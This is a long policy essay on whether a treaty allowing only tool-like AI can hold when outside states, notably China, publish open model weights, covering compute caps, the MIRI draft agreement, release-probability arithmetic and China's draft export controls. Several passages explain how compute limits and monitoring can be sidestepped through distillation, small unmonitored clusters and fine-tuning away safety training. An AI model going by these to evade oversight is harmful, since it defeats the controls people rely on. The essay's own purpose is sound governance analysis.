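# Restricting general AI when some states stay out and release open weights

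## What a tool-only regime restricts, and why released weights cross its borders

A tool-only regime allows narrow or closely supervised artificial intelligence (AI) systems and forbids or caps general, autonomous ones. No state has such a regime in force, but essays and draft treaties have proposed it. Most versions rely on governments being able to find, count and inspect the very large amounts of specialised computer hardware that the most capable AI systems have so far needed. But a finished AI model is a file, so if a developer in a state that the regime does not bind publishes it, people in member states can download it.

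Modern AI models are neural networks, mathematical structures with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the network scores well on its training task. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each a single addition or multiplication. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

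A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Modifying published weights, usually through a short round of further training (fine-tuning), produces a derivative. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing the other model's weights. Keeping weights secret therefore does not fully stop a competitor from reproducing what a model can do.

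### Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues for building AI tools but not general AI. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (competence over a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at those tasks). For a tool-only regime, general AI means systems that have all three at a high level. Tool AI either lacks at least one of them or comes with a guarantee of human control. Aguirre defines a guarantee as an estimate of the probability that something will go wrong, with a reason to believe that estimate.

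His appendix gives a rough test for each property. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks in the real world without significant supervision, or if someone can easily make it do so. Self-driving cars meet this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. GPT-4 does meet the test for generality, which AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fails because it does only one job. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does but GPT-4 does not. Systems with more of these properties face stricter requirements. The main requirement is a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risks stay below an agreed level.

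| Tier | Systems in the tier | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits, with approval in every country of use |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
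| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Only RT-4 is an outright ban. A developer may in principle build a system with all three properties if it can meet the RT-3 conditions, but Aguirre expects few to try. He would also make developers of such systems strictly liable for any harm, without proof of fault, and he thinks most companies would then not build them until they could make them trustworthy. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could claim an exemption from the stricter liability.

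The caps that define RT-4 are 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute and an inference rate of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Reporting duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, a data-centre AI chip made by NVIDIA, so the inference cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. In March 2025 no developer had trained a model above the training cap, and the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Aguirre aims the caps at superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability. He concedes that compute is a rough proxy for capability and that a cap would have to be quite low to keep out general AI that could still do serious damage, so he also needs the three-property test.

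A developer could try to evade caps of this kind by training a giant model and distilling it into a small one. Aguirre's accounting rules address this by counting the larger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total. Similarly, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used for both its base model and the fine-tuning. A regulator can apply these rules to a domestic company by demanding its training records. For weights released from an outside state, the regulator must rely mostly on what the foreign developer chooses to disclose, because the weights contain no reliable record of the computation that produced them.

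### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting advances in AI capability while leaving existing applications running. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, published it in November 2025 as a complete treaty text with commentary. The team does not call this a tool-only regime, and its proposal is stricter than Aguirre's plan in most respects. The text is useful to anyone designing a tool-only regime because the team drafted it article by article, with definitions and numbers, so a reader can check each rule against a foreign release.

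The United States and China would lead the coalition, which aims for worldwide membership. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. Other articles cover incentives to join, denying chips to non-parties, enforcement and revision.

States ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques from an approved list and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. This limit covers all later training of models that predate the agreement.

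The draft is tool-like in its exceptions. The technical body can authorise training runs that would otherwise be banned, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose systems more capable or cheaper to train, but research on particular applications (drug discovery, climate modelling, robots for specific tasks) stays legal. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to regulate by capability, but they settled on compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

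DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is three times the MIRI limit and about a three-hundredth of Aguirre's cap. A successor trained with the same amount of compute would therefore be illegal under MIRI's proposal but well within Aguirre's compute cap. The level of capability that each limit allows also changes quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Their proposed research restrictions are meant to slow this decline, but they bind only researchers in member states, and people can read training methods published elsewhere as easily as they can download weights.

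### How published weights differ from a hosted service

When a company offers a model as a hosted service, the weights stay on its servers and users send requests over the internet. The company can log those requests, refuse some of them, correct a fault for every user at once, close an account or withdraw the model. A government with authority over the company or its data centre can order it to do any of these things. Publishing the weights removes these controls in stages.

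Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, and Aguirre gives this as a reason to regulate hardware instead. He also observes that a company can usually avoid a local ban by moving its work to another country. A developer already working abroad can supply users everywhere without moving, by posting open weights once, and anyone who has a copy can then pass it on.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model in private. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, but running one takes far fewer. Llama 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, according to a manufacturer's figure that Aguirre cites. A single H100 is rated at roughly three times that. Memory is the tighter constraint. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes, which requires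 six H100s. The MIRI draft would require states to declare and monitor only chip clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small firm could therefore run a model of this size on hardware that no inspector visits, with no connection to the developer and no log that anyone else can read.

A tool-only rule is most vulnerable to people modifying released weights. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and further training can undo those adjustments. Aguirre holds that regulators should assume people will remove any safeguard they can, and he would not exempt open-weight models from the safety rules. Compute thresholds do little to prevent this. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word), so someone could fine-tune the Meta model on about four billion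 tokens before reaching the MIRI draft's lowest threshold.

Users can also change a model's tier without changing its weights. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when a programmer connects it to a web browser and a code interpreter and adds a loop that feeds each result back to it for the next step. Autonomy is a property of the assembled system, and with open weights, users assemble that system themselves. Aguirre's definition covers such systems by counting any that people can easily make autonomous, and he admits that it may be hard to build very general and capable models that don't fit this description. Read strictly, the definition puts most highly capable general models with open weights in RT-3 from the day of release, whatever their developers call them. These models could hardly meet the RT-3 conditions, because nobody can guarantee a permanent kill switch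 when anyone who downloads the weights can edit them.

Finally, releasing a model's weights removes the developer's ability to recall it. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can switch it off the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but copies already downloaded remain in use. As a partial remedy, Aguirre describes chips that need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. The authority could stop a model by withholding permission, but only on chips with the mechanism built in or added later. Scher and colleagues, drawing on other researchers' estimates, expect that developing a version robust enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years.

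Scher and colleagues accept much of this in their commentary. As of mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and because many such models have open weights, they judge it infeasible to stop people from using them. They think states can prevent large modifications, which is why they limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP. That seems reasonable for large clusters, but a small cluster outside routine monitoring could reach the limit in about ten weeks. By their figures, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Catching a violation on such hardware would depend on informants and intelligence work. Developers in states that stay out face no limit and can publish the improved derivative as a new file.

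Compute rules still have some force. Users can extend a published model's capabilities with better tools and modest fine-tuning, but a substantially stronger general model has so far required another large training run, on hardware that is expensive and hard to hide. Serving a foreign model to millions of customers also takes data centres, which a member state can inspect. A regime could tolerate a good deal of private use of older foreign weights and still hold back the most capable systems, provided that outside developers stay behind the level it restricts. If they reach that level and publish, its members will have given up the systems without escaping the risk. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt works only if it extends to every country, a condition that few treaties have met. A regime with partial membership raises the narrower question of which outside conditions would allow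 its rules to matter.

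## Deciding what would count as failure

The number of states a tool-only regime must bind depends on what its members want to prevent. If they fear that a single superintelligent system could take control from humans, the regime fails as soon as anyone anywhere runs one. If they fear engineered pathogens, it fails more gradually, because the danger grows with the number of people who have a capable model. If they want to protect jobs, or to keep autonomous agents out of hospitals and banks, a few thousand copies of a banned model on private machines hardly matter.

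Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that signatories would need to agree on why they are limiting AI, as well as on the limits, before they could write an accurate test for relaxing those limits. They need the same agreement to recognise failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of international coordination in general that rules need not be identical everywhere but have to cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard.

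### Four ways an outside state can undo the rules

The first way the restrictions could fail is that people in member states download weights published abroad. This does the most damage when the foreign model is better than any that members may legally train. Scher and colleagues, whose draft mainly controls training, concede that governments must also control inference once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, and that this would take more invasive measures.

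Firms and researchers can also move abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI argues that even a few such people could give a foreign programme disproportionate help. A company may also be able to run the banned project through a partner in an unmonitored country without moving its staff. The draft would therefore make it unlawful for a member's citizens and firms to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. Researchers who leave still need chips, so this route is probably slow unless the host country already has large data centres.

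Members may also leave because they fear falling behind, and this can happen before any forbidden system exists. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, but only on narrow conditions. Finke thinks a likely example of such a change would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. He imagines a country, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build the data centre. Because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, he recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead. In a study he cites, only 28% of 86 agreements have notice periods of four months or less. A four-month period protects members against surprise, but it also allows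 the regime to dissolve within months of an alarming report about an outsider.

Finally, an outside state can build the forbidden system in secret and never publish it. Monitoring open-weight releases would not reveal this. MIRI expects that a state might take the risk if it believed it could reach superintelligence before others could stop it. Members that doubted their ability to stop the project might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

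### Weakest links and total effort

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods by how much cooperation they need. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives polio eradication as an example of a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to stop the disease leaves every other country exposed. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, and Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that the rest of the world can succeed without them.

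With a weakest-link good, extra effort by one contributor cannot make up for another's failure. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* describes these contributions as complements rather than substitutes. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum draw a similar distinction for AI between problems that depend on a single actor and those that depend on a combination of actors.

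If one superintelligence anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing an outside state from building it is a weakest-link problem. Published weights pose the same problem if a single user could do unacceptable harm with them. If the harm instead grows with the number of users, total effort describes the problem better. Total effort also mostly fits the movement of researchers, since each departure adds a little to foreign capability, although a small team could matter a great deal once it has enough chips.

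Withdrawal fits neither description well. Members compare themselves with their nearest rival, so their willingness to stay depends on the strongest outsider. A hundred outside states without data centres would not worry them. But when a capable member leaves, the rest face a new and possibly stronger outsider, and more members may leave.

Coverage expressed as a percentage can mislead when a small uncovered part is enough to make the restriction fail. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not just their share of the world's stock. If a regime covers 95% of all chips and the world's stock doubles, the unmonitored share can stay at 5% while the number of unmonitored chips doubles.

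The comparison with polio is limited because a government that struggles to vaccinate its population usually wants the disease gone, whereas a government that permits the release of powerful weights may think the release is good. Barrett puts agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate category, mutual restraint. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that people free-ride least when the outcome depends on the smallest contribution. That result is less encouraging here because the prediction assumes that everyone values the good, and some outside states may not value the absence of general AI at all.

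### The odds that nobody releases a forbidden model

A weakest-link aim can be very hard to meet. Suppose that five outside states are able to release a forbidden model, and that each has a 10% chance of doing so in any year (a figure invented for illustration), independently of the others and of earlier years. The chance that none of them releases one in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over five years it is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. In general, if N outside states each have a yearly chance p, the chance of no release in T years is (1 − p)ᴺᵀ.

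| Capable outsiders | Chance of no release in five years, at 10% a year each | Yearly chance each may have for a 90% chance of no release in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 59% | 2.1% |

Recruiting four of the five states greatly reduces the risk but still leaves a 41% chance of failure within five years. To reach a 90% chance of success with all five outside, members would have to cut each state's yearly chance of a release to about 0.4%, or roughly one every 240 years.

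Some states may be more likely to release than others. Suppose one has a 10% chance of releasing each year and the other four have a 1% chance each. The chance of five years without a release is then 48%. Recruiting the four cautious states would raise it to 59%, but recruiting only the permissive one would raise it to 82%. A regime with fewer members can therefore be safer if it includes the states most likely to release.

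None of this requires bad intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same kind of arithmetic to N agents who each want to benefit everyone but judge an action's value with some error. If the action is harmful and each agent independently has a probability p of misjudging it and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In the paper's example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about half. An open-weight developer that sincerely believes its model is safe can be such an agent.

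States and developers do not decide independently of one another. If the same conditions always led all five outsiders to release in the same year, the chance of five years without a release would be 59%, the same as for a single outsider. If instead one open model satisfied demand, so that nobody published a second in the same year, the yearly chances would add up to 50%, and the chance of five years without a release would fall to 3%. A 10% yearly chance for each state is therefore compatible with any five-year chance between 3% and 59%, depending on how the states' decisions within a year are related.

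Shared attitudes may also persist from year to year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five governments tolerate such releases, in which case each state has a 20% chance of a release every year, and a 50% chance that all five prevent them completely. Each state's average yearly chance is still 10%, but the chance of five years without a release rises to about 50%, almost all from the case where the governments prevent releases. Recruiting one of the five now changes that figure by less than one percentage point. Changing what the governments believe about the danger would affect it far more, so a regime facing such outsiders should put more effort into shared evidence than into recruiting one more state.

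Bostrom and colleagues give some reason to think this can work. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. But the microbiologists all belonged to one profession in one country. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people often still disagree after full discussion, and that deferring to national law can shift the problem from individuals to countries, because the country that views the action most favourably is then the most likely to allow it.

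One release may also encourage others. This matters a great deal if members are trying to limit how many models circulate or how many people use them, but it makes no difference if the first release already counts as failure.

### When rarity is enough

Members who only want forbidden systems to be rare in commerce can tolerate much more. Suppose member states account for 90% of the world's commercial AI use and enforcement removes forbidden systems from 90% of that. Worldwide commercial use of such systems then falls by 81%, even if every outside developer publishes its weights. An outside state with 2% of the market can hardly affect this result, though a large one can, especially if business moves there. The loss is proportional to the state's share of the market, and members can compare it with what it would take to recruit that state.

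Limiting how many groups run a dangerous model can also reduce misuse. Suppose 1,000 groups run one privately and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year. The chance of at least one disaster is 63%. With 100 such groups, it is under 10%. Restrictions that keep nine in ten groups from running the model would therefore prevent most of the expected harm, even though the weights are already public. The regime would still have failed if any release counted as failure. To prevent that much harm, the restrictions would need to deter dangerous groups as effectively as ordinary ones, which is doubtful for a model that runs on a few chips.

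### Whether a single defector makes restriction pointless

According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, opponents of AI moratoriums often argue that the winner of the race to superintelligence would gain an advantage no rival could match. MIRI states a broader objection in its post, that one incautious project outside the agreement could cancel out every member's restraint. By this argument, a partial agreement might even make matters worse, because the most careful developers would slow down while the reckless ones continued.

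The objection that a tool-only regime is pointless if any state stays out is wrong for many of the harms that might motivate such a regime. One defector does not restore the previous level of commercial use or give every would-be attacker the means to run a model. The objection is more serious when the aim leaves no room for error, such as preventing superintelligence anywhere. Even then, the regime is not pointless, because getting more states to join lowers the risk. In the earlier example, reducing the number of states outside from five to one cuts the five-year chance of a release from 93% to 41%.

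MIRI replies that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could slow, detect and, if necessary, disrupt outside projects. In the example, this would lower each outsider's yearly chance. But MIRI's coalition includes both the United States and China, and its claim that nobody outside could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware depends on both being members. Without China, the coalition would face a state that already has large AI developers and is trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain. In that case, MIRI's reply is a much stronger argument that the coalition could delay outside projects than that it could prevent them.

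Delay is useful if people use the time well. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence: prevention, response before a catastrophe becomes global, and resilience if it does. Extra years could let hospitals, software companies and governments strengthen the last two before a dangerous model spreads. Scher and colleagues doubt that such defences would be enough against superintelligence. Still, they think a pause of only five years might reduce risk substantially, but might also be too short.

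Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models the case for delay mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by e⁻ˢ. In Gan's illustrative calibration, one year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, so the later danger falls to about 36% of what it would have been. This shows how delay could reduce danger, but it is weak evidence of how much, because Gan chose the rate of learning to make the model match another group's judgement about how far regulation could reduce risk.

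In the same model, a paused leader keeps its lead for longer than the initial gap suggests, because a follower has less to copy as it catches up. But when Gan lets the follower race, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe raise it for the world as a whole. One such rule is a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader mostly in the late stages of development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If that is roughly true of real outsiders, a regime that binds only the most careful developers could increase the danger, even if it covers most of the world's chips.

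## Judging whether China will keep releasing open weights

In the earlier calculation, recruiting the one permissive outsider lowered the risk more than recruiting four cautious ones. China is the obvious candidate, because several of its companies publish the weights of strong general models and its government has so far let them. That could change if the companies decide that publishing no longer benefits them, or if the government stops them.

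### What laboratories gain by publishing

Publishing weights suits companies that are behind. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes Chinese developers as fast followers that gave up revenue in return for trust, users and brand recognition. A shortage of chips also encourages them to publish. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China makes up for this shortage by letting developers around the world improve its models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American computing power. A company short of chips would struggle to serve many foreign customers from its own data centres, but people who download weights supply their own hardware.

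Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but began releasing open weights after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that publishing made the company famous, and that it could then earn money from hosted access and partnerships. Trust is also a reason to release weights, and it matters most in the United States. Li said Americans would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company. If they run the weights on their own machines, they don't have to send data to China.

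Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Many AI developers write their software for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which makes it hard for them to switch to other chips. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run a model well once its weights are public. Liang said that Chinese products were quickly reducing CUDA's advantage, but that production capacity was still short and it took four Huawei chips to match one from NVIDIA.

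The Chinese state has its own reasons to approve open releases. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. Chinese officials also present open models as help for developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. The United States has no legal tool to stop this spread. Its one attempt to control weights, a rule issued in January 2025, covered only closed models, and the government rescinded it before it took effect.

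A laboratory could get some of these benefits without publishing its weights, by sharing them privately with Chinese ministries and chipmakers. Only the benefits abroad, such as fame, trust and free improvements by outside developers, depend on letting anyone download the model. A company that already has a reputation and enough chips to serve its customers would therefore lose less by keeping its next model's weights private.

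### Why some models stay closed

Some Chinese companies already keep models closed. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has not released the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max, which it sells through an application programming interface (API) that lets customers' software send requests to a hosted model. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical team argued in January 2026 for releasing weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue.

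If more companies found API revenue attractive, fewer would release their weights, but a few companies keeping their models closed would hardly help a tool-only regime. Suppose six Chinese laboratories can each build a model that the regime forbids, and each independently has an even chance of keeping it closed (again, invented figures). The chance that all six models stay closed is 1 in 64, whereas a government order could close them all at once.

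A tool-only regime would change these incentives. If American companies stopped releasing general models, Chinese companies would no longer be followers and would have less reason to give away their best work to attract attention. But member states would probably block hosted Chinese services that break their rules, and publishing weights might then be the only way for a Chinese company to reach people in those states. Nobody can predict which effect would be stronger, so members should not assume that Chinese companies will behave the same way after the regime starts.

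### Kimi K3 and the government's tolerance

The clearest recent case is Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. In blind tests by developers, K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website or app that users see). This result does not show that K3 matched the best closed models overall. Still, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

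On 7 July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also suggested making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Moonshot published K3's weights twenty days after that report.

A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang one explanation for this tolerance. He said that few people have the hardware to run China's largest models at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States has the hardware but already has stronger models of its own. The first reason will weaken as chips get cheaper and more plentiful. The second would no longer hold if the United States joined a tool-only regime and gave up its stronger general models. A Chinese release could then give the US government a model it had promised not to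 build, which might make Beijing more cautious.

### The Chinese debate on tiered control

Chinese legal scholars have argued for several years that the state should treat models according to their risk. At a May 2026 roundtable held by a court under the Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar in Beijing, raised the problem that neither the developer nor the regulator can trace weights after others have modified them and passed them on. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with the government. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed.

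Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. This proposal comes closer than most Chinese ones to the concerns behind a tool-only regime, because Huang would judge a model by what people could do with it.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining tiered control to the public. In August, Cheung and Wang concluded that Beijing was converging on this approach but had not yet put it into legislation. The government published a draft two months later.

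### What Announcement 48 covers

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

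The entry on large models is one of the seventeen. It covers a model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code and architecture, along with methods for training the model and running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it passes any one of three tests:

- **Compute:** the developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters, another name for weights.
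- **Ranking:** it is among the global top ten in some respect at the time of export.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had passed the compute test, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four models pass the size test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Meituan all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

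A size test catches models that a compute test misses, because mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of the network for each token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. Training compute depends on the active parameters, and the rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token. Alibaba would therefore have to train this model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with about seven trillion if every parameter were active. However, developers choose a model's size, so a company could avoid a size test by stopping just below two trillion parameters.

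The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. It refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. A model can qualify through overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree, and that a top-ten place on a single narrow measure could be enough. Because the test applies at the time of export, a company could also wait until newer models push its own out of the top ten, in which case the entry would only delay publication.

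These thresholds are a poor match for a tool-only regime. The compute threshold is a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft and a tenth of Aguirre's cap. The MIRI draft would ban a successor to DeepSeek-V3 trained with the same compute, but that model would use about a thirtieth of the Chinese threshold. Its developer could export it without a licence unless it was very large, highly ranked or covered by another entry. If member states withdrew their own general models, Chinese models would move up the rankings and more of them would need licences.

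Other entries depend on a model's training data. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the international law firm Akin, lists a prohibition on exporting models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and a licence requirement for those trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that these entries can apply even when only the weights leave China. The entries do not depend on model size, so a fairly small model could fall under them. The draft exempts models whose training data contained no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer also meets several safety conditions.

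### Selling access, transferring weights and publishing them

The draft treats only some kinds of foreign use as exports. In the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses an API never obtains the model itself. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that delivering the weights counts as an export even if the Chinese company keeps its intellectual property rights.

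| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| As new weights that anyone can download | Export, with an automatic licence promised |
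| As weights that are already public | Exempt |

The ministry promises that companies can export open-source releases almost as soon as they report them. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the English wording as "proceed upon registration". The draft would make it easier for a company to give weights to everyone than to sell them to one foreign customer. This makes more sense if the government still wants the influence and outside improvements that publication brings than if the ministry mainly wants to keep powerful models out of foreign hands.

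Because public technology is exempt, the ministry can intervene only when a model's weights are first uploaded. Kimi K3 is large enough to fall under the controls, but they would not cover its weights, which were public before the draft appeared. Its successor would be a new export. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have a reason to release large models before the final rule takes effect.

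Another gap is that the ministry has not defined lightweight versions in detail, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which warns companies not to rely on the label alone. If the final rules define the term loosely, a developer could distil a restricted model into a smaller one and ship it on foreign phones and computers without a licence.

### The registration duty and what followed

The licensing rules are still proposals, but a temporary duty to register took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies to all 40 technologies, including exports already under way on that date. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim duty, and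 thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

The rule on foreign ownership also makes it harder for a laboratory to escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had relocated to Singapore, but a Chinese security review later forced the companies to undo the deal. ChinaTalk expects that once the draft is final, similar deals will need an export licence, and companies will remain under Chinese jurisdiction even if they relocate first.

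The registration form is awkward for an open release because it asks for the recipient, user and end use, none of which a developer can know when anyone can download the file. It also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster, wrote that two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Yuyuan Tantian had reason to reassure the industry, and registration is easier than obtaining a licence. Even so, both companies published under the interim rules, and the whole process took six days at most.

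Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax had released a model on ChinaTalk's list of those above two trillion parameters, and no Chinese model passed the compute test. The two companies may have expected a top-ten ranking, had larger models ready, fallen under another entry or registered as a precaution. Whatever the reason, the duty already applies to more than the four very large models.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article the law firm posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. That is weak evidence that the ministry had not finalised them by then, because law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them. Anyone relying on the thresholds should first check whether the ministry has issued the revised catalogue and whether it kept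 the automatic licences.

### Intellectual property, security or leverage

Observers disagree about what the government wants from these controls, and each explanation suggests a different future for open weights.

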